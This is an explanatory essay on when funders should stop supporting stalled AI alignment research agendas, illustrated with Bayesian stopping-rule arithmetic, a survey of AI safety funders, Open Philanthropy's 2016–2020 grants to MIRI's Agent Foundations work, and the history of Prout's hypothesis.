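# When to stop funding a stalled AI alignment research agenda

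## The choice a funder faces when an alignment agenda stalls

AI alignment research aims to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute adds that methods which work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

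A research agenda is a set of linked problems and methods that a group pursues over years because it expects that solving the problems will help align AI. Most of the effort goes into agendas that study existing models. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives typical examples: measuring how aligned a model is, working out what it computes internally, monitoring it with a second model, and supervising it on tasks that its overseers can barely judge. Other agendas start from mathematics or philosophy. Their researchers ask, for instance, what an agent is or when a system that rewrites itself would keep its goals, and they can work for years before they have anything an outsider would recognise as a result. A minority agenda is one that few researchers work on and that most experts in the field think is unlikely to succeed.

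A funder might support a stalled agenda because nobody yet knows which approaches will last. A funder who backs only the favourites has nothing to fall back on if they share a flaw. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant for outside research, OpenAI argued that some work should still matter if today's dominant methods do not scale as expected.

However, this argument applies just as well to an agenda that will never produce results. After five years without a result, outsiders can hardly tell such an agenda from a slow one.

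Funders have standard tools for this choice. A milestone is a result, stated in advance with a date, used to judge progress. A stage gate is a planned review between two phases of funding, at which the funder releases, changes or refuses the next phase. A kill criterion is a condition, written down before the work starts, under which funding stops. All of these require someone to say beforehand what progress would look like, which is hard in much of alignment theory because it is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the basic problems, methods or standards of success. A grant can include the milestone "prove this theorem by 2028", but the team may discover in the first year that it was the wrong theorem. Dropping it would then be progress, even though the team would miss the milestone.

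A funder can err by stopping an agenda that would have succeeded, or by continuing to pay for one after the evidence no longer justifies the cost. The second error is easier to notice because the spending appears in the accounts, while the first usually goes undetected because nobody finds out that the agenda would have worked unless someone else takes up the idea again.

### A worked example

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being viable. If it is viable, it has a 20% chance each year of producing its decisive result; otherwise it never will. A year of work costs 2 units, and success is worth 200.

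Imagine a thousand such agendas. A hundred are viable and 900 are not. In the first year, 20 of the viable ones succeed, which leaves 80 viable agendas among 980 silent ones, or 8.2%. In the second year another 16 succeed, leaving 64 among 964, or 6.6%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After n silent years it gives:

chance of being viable = (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9)

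Another year of funding costs 2 units, and the probability that it returns 200 units is 0.2 times this chance. The year covers its cost only if the chance is at least 2/(0.2 × 200), or 5%.

| Silent years so far | Chance that the agenda is viable | Expected return on one more year (cost: 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.0 | Fund |
| 1 | 8.2% | 3.3 | Fund |
| 2 | 6.6% | 2.7 | Fund |
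| 3 | 5.4% | 2.2 | Fund |
| 4 | 4.4% | 1.7 | Stop |

So funding stops after the fourth silent year. It is enough to look one year ahead, because silence can only lower the chance: if the next year does not pay, no later year will. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, used the same rule in a model of a principal who hires someone to work on a project that may or may not be feasible. They also derived a formula for the stopping time:

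t = 1 + log[ (c / (λ − c)) × ((1 − β) / β) ] / log(1 − λ)

Here β is the starting chance that the project is viable, λ is the yearly success rate of a viable project, and c is the cost of a year as a fraction of the value of success. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and c = 0.01, the formula gives 4.35, which rounds down to four full years of funding.

By the end of the fourth year the funder has spent 8 units. This is a sunk cost, money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover, so it does not enter the calculation for the fifth year. The decision would be the same if those four years had cost 80 units. The past matters only as evidence, through the number of years without results. Experiments suggest that sponsors find this hard to act on, and that many fall into escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because they chose it or have already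 invested in it.

Even the best rule makes many mistakes. Of the hundred viable agendas in the thousand, 59 deliver within four years, and the funder wrongly stops the other 41 despite acting reasonably. Funding every agenda for up to ten years would let about 30 of those 41 deliver, but it would turn an average gain of 4 units per agenda into an average loss of 1, because the 900 hopeless agendas would also get ten years of funding. Finding one good agenda among those a funder ended is therefore weak evidence that the funder's rule was bad.

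### How the answer depends on speed

The 20% in the example was an assumption. The next table changes it and leaves everything else alone.

| Yearly chance of a result, if viable | Chance of viability needed to fund another year | Silent years before funding stops | Share of viable agendas cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Never funded | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 (only breaks even) | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 41% |
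| 30% | 3.3% | 4 | 24% |
| 50% | 2% | 3 | 13% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 2 | 4% |

At a 50% success rate, the funder stops after three years without results, compared with four at 20%. At 5%, the funder should never begin, because the first year costs 2 units and has an expected return of 1. Halac and colleagues found the same pattern, with the best stopping time first rising and then falling as the success rate goes up. This happens because a higher rate makes each year of work more productive but also makes each year without results stronger evidence that the agenda won't work.

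When to stop funding an agenda depends on how quickly a viable one should show results. For a new battery, a funder can estimate this from how long earlier batteries took. There is no such record for early theoretical work, and nobody knows how long it should take.

The difficulty remains even if the funder admits not knowing how quickly a viable agenda would produce results. Suppose the funder thinks a viable agenda is equally likely to be fast, with a 50% chance of producing results each year, or slow, with a 5% chance. By the same arithmetic, the funder would stop after two years without results, when the agenda still has a 6% chance of being viable. Almost four fifths of that chance belongs to the slow version. The two years have mostly ruled out the fast version, and the slow version was never worth funding at these prices.

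The value assigned to success is also open to dispute. People who regard alignment as a matter of human survival will find 200 units far too low. If success is worth 2,000, the funder should wait 14 years without results at the 20% rate and 34 at the 5% rate. A high enough value can justify almost any grant, so the funder has good reason to set it before results stop coming.

### What the calculation leaves out

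In the example, each year brings either a decisive result or nothing. Real agendas also produce lemmas, failed proofs, new definitions and the occasional surprise, which can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the fourth year also brought a partial result that a viable agenda is two and a half times as likely to produce as an unviable one. The chance of viability would rise from 4.4% to 10.2%, reversing the drop from four years without results. A sceptic who thinks any clever group could have produced the same result, whether or not its agenda was viable, would stay at 4.4%. Much of the disagreement about a stalled theory agenda is over how much more likely a viable agenda is to produce such results. The philosopher Imre Lakatos looked for a general test to separate declining research programmes from healthy ones, but in a pre-paradigmatic field even specialists may interpret the same lemma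 differently.

The example also assumes that the agenda's failure carries no information about anything else. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, dropped that assumption. In his model, a solver can try several approaches, each either valid or flawed, to a problem that is either easy or hard. A lack of success may mean that the approach is flawed, or that the problem is hard and even a valid approach needs longer. A solver who knows how hard the problem is does best to try the approaches one at a time and never return to an earlier one, but a solver who doesn't know does best to go back. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until time 2.12, and then on both at once.

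If a second approach also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, which partly excuses the first approach's earlier failure and raises the probability that the first approach is valid. Success on the first approach is still expected to take longer than before, and its prospects improve only relative to starting something new. A funder with several alignment theory agendas that have produced no results should therefore not judge each one separately, since their shared lack of results is also evidence that the problem is hard. Some decisions to stop should also be provisional. A team that disbands without writing anything down leaves little to return to, which is one argument for an exit grant, a last grant that gives a team time to finish, publish and find other support.

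The example also doesn't allow for funders and researchers who want or know different things. Models that do allow for this differ on whether work stops too late or too early. In Wu's version with an investor and an entrepreneur, the entrepreneur stays too long on each approach and tries too few new ones. Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, studied a research project whose completion time and chance of success are both uncertain, and found that funding stops earlier than is efficient, whether or not the financier can observe how the entrepreneur uses the money. Halac and colleagues found that when the principal can see neither the agent's ability nor the agent's effort, the less able agent typically gets too little time. All three models are about contracts with a payoff that both sides can recognise. An alignment grant rarely has one, so the models show which pressures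 to expect but not how strong each one is.

An alignment theory is worth much less if it arrives too late to influence how developers build transformative AI. Many experts now think such AI may arrive sooner than they once expected, perhaps within a few years, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a statement by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Suppose that in the worked example the value of success falls by 40 units a year, from 200 to 160 to 120, because less time remains to put a result into practice. Funding the third year is then worthwhile only if the chance of viability is at least 8.3%. After two silent years the chance is 6.6%, so funding stops two years earlier than in the original example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for alignment theory, made a similar argument about deadlines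 when it turned away from research.

AI progress can also strengthen the case for funding a stalled agenda. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, argues that frontier systems can now make nontrivial progress on theory themselves. If so, the yearly success rate is not constant, and a lack of results before such tools existed is poor evidence about the years after. Ten years without results at a rate of 5% lower the chance that the agenda is viable only from 10% to 6.2%. If AI assistance then lifts the rate to 20%, the threshold for funding drops to 5% and the agenda becomes worth funding for the first time. A funder should ask for evidence that the rate has changed, because every stalled team has an incentive to say it has.

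The last omission is the value of variety, which was the original reason for backing a minority agenda. Suppose mainstream methods have a 60% chance of aligning advanced AI, and a second solution would add nothing. If the minority agenda's prospects are independent of the mainstream's, its success is needed only 40% of the time and is worth 80 units on average instead of 200. The threshold rises to 12.5%, and the funder should not start. Now suppose the agenda still has a 10% chance overall but can succeed only where the mainstream fails. Its success keeps the full value of 200, and the original four years stand. On these numbers, the agenda has to be most promising in the cases where the popular methods fail, not merely different from them, and its supporters should be able to explain why it would be.

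### Who pays, and which agendas are small

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The estimates below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by Manifund, a small grantmaking platform. They cover AI safety broadly, including policy work, and count some money twice because funders also give through one another.

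| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Funding is more concentrated than the table suggests, because Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its own evaluators, so a team that Coefficient Giving turns down can still get a second opinion there, though part of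 the money also comes from Moskovitz.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The published conditions concern how fast the organisation grows, not its research results, so the grant resembles a stage gate only a little.

Governments also fund alignment research, on a smaller scale. The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that UK AISI set up with companies, charities and other public bodies, received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million. Applications are closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

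Some funds for theoretical research have far less money. According to Manifund, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, awarded $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. More money for the field as a whole does not guarantee more for such work. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff time and expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to focus on its most important bets.

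The agendas differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated the number of full-time staff on each, but the figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours per entry.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs | over 500 |
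| Reverse engineering | Break a trained model into parts and work out what each computes | 100–200 |
| Natural abstractions | Look for concepts that different minds would share | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Study whether a system that modifies itself can keep its goals | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations that predict a network's rare behaviour | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Look for the brain circuits behind human social instincts | 1–5 |
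| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that defines alignment | 3 |

Experts may think well of work that few people have the training to pursue, so an agenda with a small staff is not necessarily a minority agenda, but it is fragile. Arb Research names four funders for the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda, and one, the Astera Institute, for brain-like AGI safety. If the sole funder of a group of one to five people withdraws, the whole line of work may end.

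## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's theory work, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to estimate how much funding MIRI's alignment theory agenda deserved. MIRI was founded in 2000 but switched to full-time technical research only in 2013. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews it had commissioned, and MIRI published its replies, so outsiders can check much of the argument.

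### What MIRI was trying to do

MIRI called the agenda Agent Foundations. MIRI's researchers thought that people would struggle to align a system smarter than themselves without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that existing theories of reasoning had basic gaps. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the researchers imagined designing an aligned AI in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter, and worked on the obstacles that remained even then.

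One such obstacle is logical uncertainty. Someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 lacks only the time to compute it, unlike someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed and so lacks a fact about the world. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) that ordinary probability theory can't handle uncertainty about the digit. The theory requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If it is not a 7, the reasoner must give the claim a probability of zero. About 10% is the sensible answer for someone who hasn't done the computation, but it breaks the rules in both cases.

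An advanced AI would constantly face this problem, because it would have to reason about programs it had no time to run. MIRI was looking for a theory rather than a practical algorithm. Soares hoped for something like classical probability theory, which helps engineers design and analyse systems that only approximate it.

### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to the risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned reflection, the problem of a system that reasons about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano,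 one of its advisors, might have helped write.

Christiano was one of four technical advisors, with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two groups different questions. The outside reviewers judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the theory of reasoning. The advisors judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

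Meanwhile Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

Qualified reviewers were hard to find, and Open Philanthropy got only one outsider to review the reflection paper. This reviewer estimated, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisors who read the paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics longer than the other advisors, but he was also the one with a possible conflict of interest. In a field this small,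 the people who know the subject best have often worked with the team under review.

Before any reviews arrived, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave rough probabilities that an outside reviewer would call each paper "good", "meh" or "bad".

| Paper or result | Subject | Soares's forecast of "good" | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | A proof-checking system that can reason about its own proofs | 10% | One reviewer, favourable |
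| Inductive Coherence | Probabilities for mathematical claims that respect the logical links between them | 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | Predicting computations whose answers arrive very late | 8% | Two reviewers, both critical |
| Optimal Predictors (draft) | A Bayesian notion of approximation | 25% | Two reviewers; opinions of the draft were very mixed |
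| Logical induction (not yet written up) | A general method for logical uncertainty | None | No outside review, because MIRI asked for confidentiality |

### What the reviewers found

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the reflection paper. The advisors compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

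The advisors generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036. That scenario looks much more likely now than it did in 2016, because deep learning underlies all the leading AI systems, so the objection has become stronger. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that the agenda had little potential compared with other work it could fund. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative".

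The reviews support the comparison with a graduate student only roughly. Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. For Asymptotic Convergence, one reviewer said a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and longer, perhaps a month or two, to write a formally correct argument. For Inductive Coherence, one reviewer left the question blank and the other could not judge.

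### What an unimpressed reviewer can show

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to talk with its researchers. If a bad review is equally likely either way, it is not evidence about progress.

A milder version of the claim is more plausible. If reviewers rarely appreciate good work, and even more rarely praise bad work, a funder should give far more weight to praise than to indifference. Suppose a reviewer praises the work with probability 20% if the progress is real and 5% if it is not. A funder who starts with a 10% chance that the progress is real should lower it only to 8.6% after an unimpressed review, but raise it to 31% after a favourable one. One favourable review would cancel eight unimpressed ones. These numbers are invented, though the 20% is close to Soares's own forecasts.

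Some criticisms are stronger evidence than a reviewer's indifference, because a reviewer can make them without sharing MIRI's outlook. One outsider found gaps in the proofs of Asymptotic Convergence, but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications. Two readers of Inductive Coherence, an outsider and an advisor, made the same objection, which holds however little context they had: a guarantee about what a system will eventually believe gives little information about a system that must act after thinking for a limited time.

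MIRI also had an argument for why good work would look unimpressive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, wrote before the reviews that usable safety ideas would probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with them. He argued that a result that looks hard marks a place where researchers are still confused. He may be right about the best ideas, since many good ideas seem obvious afterwards, but trivial ideas seem obvious too, and his argument gives a funder no way to tell the good from the trivial. Soares more usefully suggested judging MIRI's intuitions over time by its record of solving the problems it had chosen.

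The review also had two weaknesses. The first was that it treated Inductive Coherence and Asymptotic Convergence as separate papers, while Soares had counted them as one result. Inductive Coherence gives a method that respects logical links between claims, and Asymptotic Convergence gives one that learns statistical patterns among them. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple ways of doing each did not fit together. One advisor noticed this anyway, and could imagine it turning into something more exciting.

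Second, the review had no control group. Open Philanthropy did not show the same reviewers early theory papers from another field that later proved important, so nobody can say how often such reviewers fail to recognise good theory at an early stage.

### Half a million dollars and a warning

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because of the review, it instead gave $500,000 for one year, when MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million. It thought it could justify any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would best signal its attitude.

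Several of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five papers:

- The assessment might be wrong, and few other funders would support such unusual research.
- MIRI could bring more people, and more varied approaches, into AI safety.
- Some of its staff had begun a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which Open Philanthropy might come to rate more highly.
- MIRI had helped to define the problem of aligning AI with human values when hardly anyone else was working on it.
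- Its senior staff had given the review a lot of their time, which Open Philanthropy thought deserved a "participation grant".

Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but that it was "unlikely to continue renewing support to MIRI 2-3 years from now" without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

Open Philanthropy's plan to reassess MIRI after two years resembles a kill criterion, since it was written down in advance and had a rough date. The plan listed three possibilities, joined by "and/or". MIRI could make a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of its theory, produce impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or have some new positive impact "along some other dimension". The third possibility could cover almost anything, and Open Philanthropy did not say who would judge the case for the theory or how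 strong it had to be. MIRI could therefore make no further progress on Agent Foundations and still qualify for renewal.

That vagueness was partly reasonable, because the grant supported an organisation and not just its theory. But Open Philanthropy could have set a stricter criterion for the theory, for example that by September 2018 three of its four advisors rate Agent Foundations at least as promising as the typical safety project it funded. The advisors might have judged wrongly, but everyone could have seen whether MIRI had passed the test.

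MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It remained more confident than the reviewers because the two papers they liked least had led directly to the fifth result, logical induction.

### Logical induction, step by step

Garrabrant and colleagues released the full paper in September 2016, the same month MIRI announced the grant. Their method treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50%.

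Each day, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a list. Traders then buy and sell shares using any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time does not grow exponentially with the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, across all outcomes that the theorems so far have not ruled out. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a compact version of this definition.

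The digits of π show why the definition leads to sensible beliefs. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for digit after digit far into the expansion. A trader could sell a share on each digit and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents per share. By sizing its bets carefully and waiting for earlier ones to settle, it could earn an unlimited amount. A market that no trader can exploit must therefore bring the price close to 10 cents, unless some fast method of predicting the digits exists.

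To prove that such a market is possible, the paper builds one from three procedures:

1. The Budgeter limits each trader's losses. It scales down any trade that could cost a trader more than its budget of b dollars.
2. The TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. Trader number k joins on day k, in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and each version has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The losses of all these versions together can never exceed $2. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too.
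3. The MarketMaker sets the day's prices after looking at how the firm would respond to them. It looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

The firm can then never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which stays below $1. Since the firm cannot make unlimited profits, neither can any of the traders in it.

The third step depends on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology. The MarketMaker raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. The theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment, provided that the traders respond smoothly to prices. This condition also deals with the paradox of a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who always buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would leave the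 market with no stable price. If traders have to change their orders gradually, there is a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do nothing.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. They presented this as evidence that their definition of logical induction captures part of good reasoning.

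The result addresses one complaint from the 2016 review, in which an outsider had asked why the properties in Inductive Coherence were the right ones to study. A single principle now produced a family of them. The result leaves another complaint unresolved, because the guarantees still hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Readers who thought basic theory could help align AI had good reason to be encouraged, but those who doubted this could admire the mathematics without being persuaded.

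### The renewal of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. It said that the field in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered the reviewer outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

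Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the work's likely value, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. But it wrote that there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. It said that it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review, and that this review mattered because of the other points in MIRI's favour.

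The review partly met the 2016 conditions. It gave Open Philanthropy the evidence of technical quality it had lacked, and it came from someone whose judgement Open Philanthropy trusted. But the first condition concerned the work's relevance, and the advisors still had doubts about that. MIRI would probably still have failed the stricter test suggested above.

A single favourable review also counts for less the more people the funder asked. If each reviewer praises worthless work 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, a funder who consults 20 of them about worthless work has a 64% chance of hearing praise from at least one. Open Philanthropy did not publish the new review or say how many people it had consulted. But the reviewer praised a new and stronger result, so the review was more than a second opinion on the old papers.

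### The grants of 2019 and 2020

The reassessment that Open Philanthropy had planned for 2018 fell in the middle of the three-year grant. For the next decision, in February 2019, Open Philanthropy used a different procedure, described in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019). A small committee of staff and outside advisors read and discussed material from several large grantees. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of it, and the average of the votes set the grant amounts.

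| Awarded | Amount | Period | Average per year | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5M | Review of five results, plus other reasons |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25M | One very positive review; about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33M | Average of committee votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85M | Average of committee votes |

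The four grants add up to $14.6 million, and some of them overlapped. MIRI (2019) reported that the February 2019 grant was originally $2,112,500 and came on top of the last payment of the 2017 grant. This raised Open Philanthropy's support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the larger figure in the table because Open Philanthropy added money that November.

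The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of the budgets MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021. Most of the grant came from the foundation Good Ventures, which gave $6,243,750 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, 2020).

Neither write-up contains a new assessment of the research. In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before and that the committee had set the grant amount. It acknowledged that it found it hard to understand each grantee well enough to provide the oversight it wanted, and it warned other donors that its investigations were often shallower than those donors seemed to think.

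Averaging votes also makes it hard to stop funding a grantee. If four members of a five-person committee vote to give a grantee nothing and the fifth votes for $5 million, the grantee receives $1 million. Funding ends only if every member votes for zero. Averaging can combine different views about the size of a grant, but it is a poor way to enforce a kill criterion. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022.

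### Sensible updating, or a criterion that never bound

One reading is that Open Philanthropy behaved as a patient funder of long shots should. It began with a small grant because it was unsure, and gave more when a rare kind of evidence emerged. Few other funders would have replaced it, and it valued MIRI for more than its theory. On this view the 2016 warning worked, because Open Philanthropy had told MIRI to produce a better case and the case had improved a year later.

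The other reading is that the warning never had any force, because its conditions were so loose that MIRI could hardly fail them. Open Philanthropy made a three-year commitment before the reassessment was due, then published no reassessment. Its largest funding increase came in 2020, when it reported no change in the arguments. A funder caught in escalation of commitment might leave a similar record, but so might one that had good news and chose not to publish it.

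The first reading fits the 2017 grant well, because logical induction was a real advance on the papers the reviewers had disliked, and favourable opinions from qualified people were rare enough to deserve weight. The second reading fits the 2020 grant better, because tripling the yearly amount needs a reason, and the only one on the public record is an average of votes.

MIRI's replies suggest a deeper problem with the criterion. Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisors to two questions: how hard it would be to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. He accepted many of the criticisms of the papers and said that neither of two papers was particularly compelling on its own. When an advisor cited a practical improvement in reinforcement learning as a better model for research,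 Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

More reviews of MIRI's proofs could not have settled either question. A more direct test of the disagreement might have been whether, by 2020, any machine learning group had used MIRI's theory to design or analyse a working system. MIRI could have objected that four years was too short for basic research, and the two sides would then have had to agree on a longer period in advance. They never set such a test, and MIRI itself ended the work through decisions it made in 2020 and 2024.

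## How long a slow theory deserves: Prout's hypothesis, Lakatos and Feyerabend

Some theories have needed far more than four years to show their worth. Prout's hypothesis, a claim about atoms, seemed false for most of a century and turned out to be largely right. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos discussed it in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Musgrave.

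### What a reviewer could have known in 1860

In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed, in an anonymous paper, that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. This would make sense if all atoms were built from hydrogen. By 1843 careful measurements of carbon and oxygen fit his hypothesis, but chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 did not.

Supporters changed the hypothesis to fit the measurements. The Swiss chemist Jean de Marignac, who had measured chlorine himself, suggested using half a hydrogen atom as the unit, and Jean-Baptiste Dumas, in France, later allowed quarters as well. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas reported the results of many years' work in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860). He had started with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle and ended by calling it "nothing but an illusion".

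A smaller unit makes the rule easier to satisfy. A weight chosen at random lies on average 0.25 from the nearest multiple of 1, but only 0.063 from the nearest multiple of a quarter. The table applies this to the 1860 measurements of silver, chlorine, potassium, sodium, nitrogen, sulphur and lead.

| Unit (hydrogen = 1) | Average distance of the seven weights from a multiple | Average distance for random weights |
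|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 0.057 | 0.125 |
| 1/4 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

Halving the unit improved the fit a lot, partly because Marignac had chosen the new unit to suit chlorine. After a second halving, to a quarter of the original unit, the seven weights fit Prout's rule little better than random numbers would.

A funder in 1860 might have asked a chemist whether to pay for ten more years of work on Prout's hypothesis. The chemist could have known that chlorine's atomic weight really was fractional, because Stas had taken far more care over the purity of his samples than Marignac had in the 1840s and still got nearly the same figure, 35.46 compared with 35.456. Marignac expected that even better experiments would bring the numbers no closer to Prout's, and he was right.

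The chemist could also have known that "illusion" was too strong a word. Marignac thought too many weights lay close to Prout's values by accident, and he suspected that some unknown cause was disturbing a real law. He even wondered whether an atom might weigh slightly more or less than the sum of its parts, as physicists later found it does.

Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5 mainly because chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in weight. About 76% of chlorine atoms weigh 35 units and 24% weigh 37. Nobody in 1860 could have known this, and even careful chemical purification could not separate the two. Some of Prout's apparent successes were luck. Silver's atomic weight is near 108 because silver is a nearly equal mixture of atoms that weigh about 107 and 109.

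William Crookes came close to the answer in 1886, when he suggested that some atomic weights "merely represented a mean value". He tried to show this with new methods of chemical separation, but they failed. The explanation came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford's school, which was studying radioactivity and had not set out to rescue Prout's hypothesis. Atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons of nearly equal weight, and the nucleus of ordinary hydrogen is a single proton.

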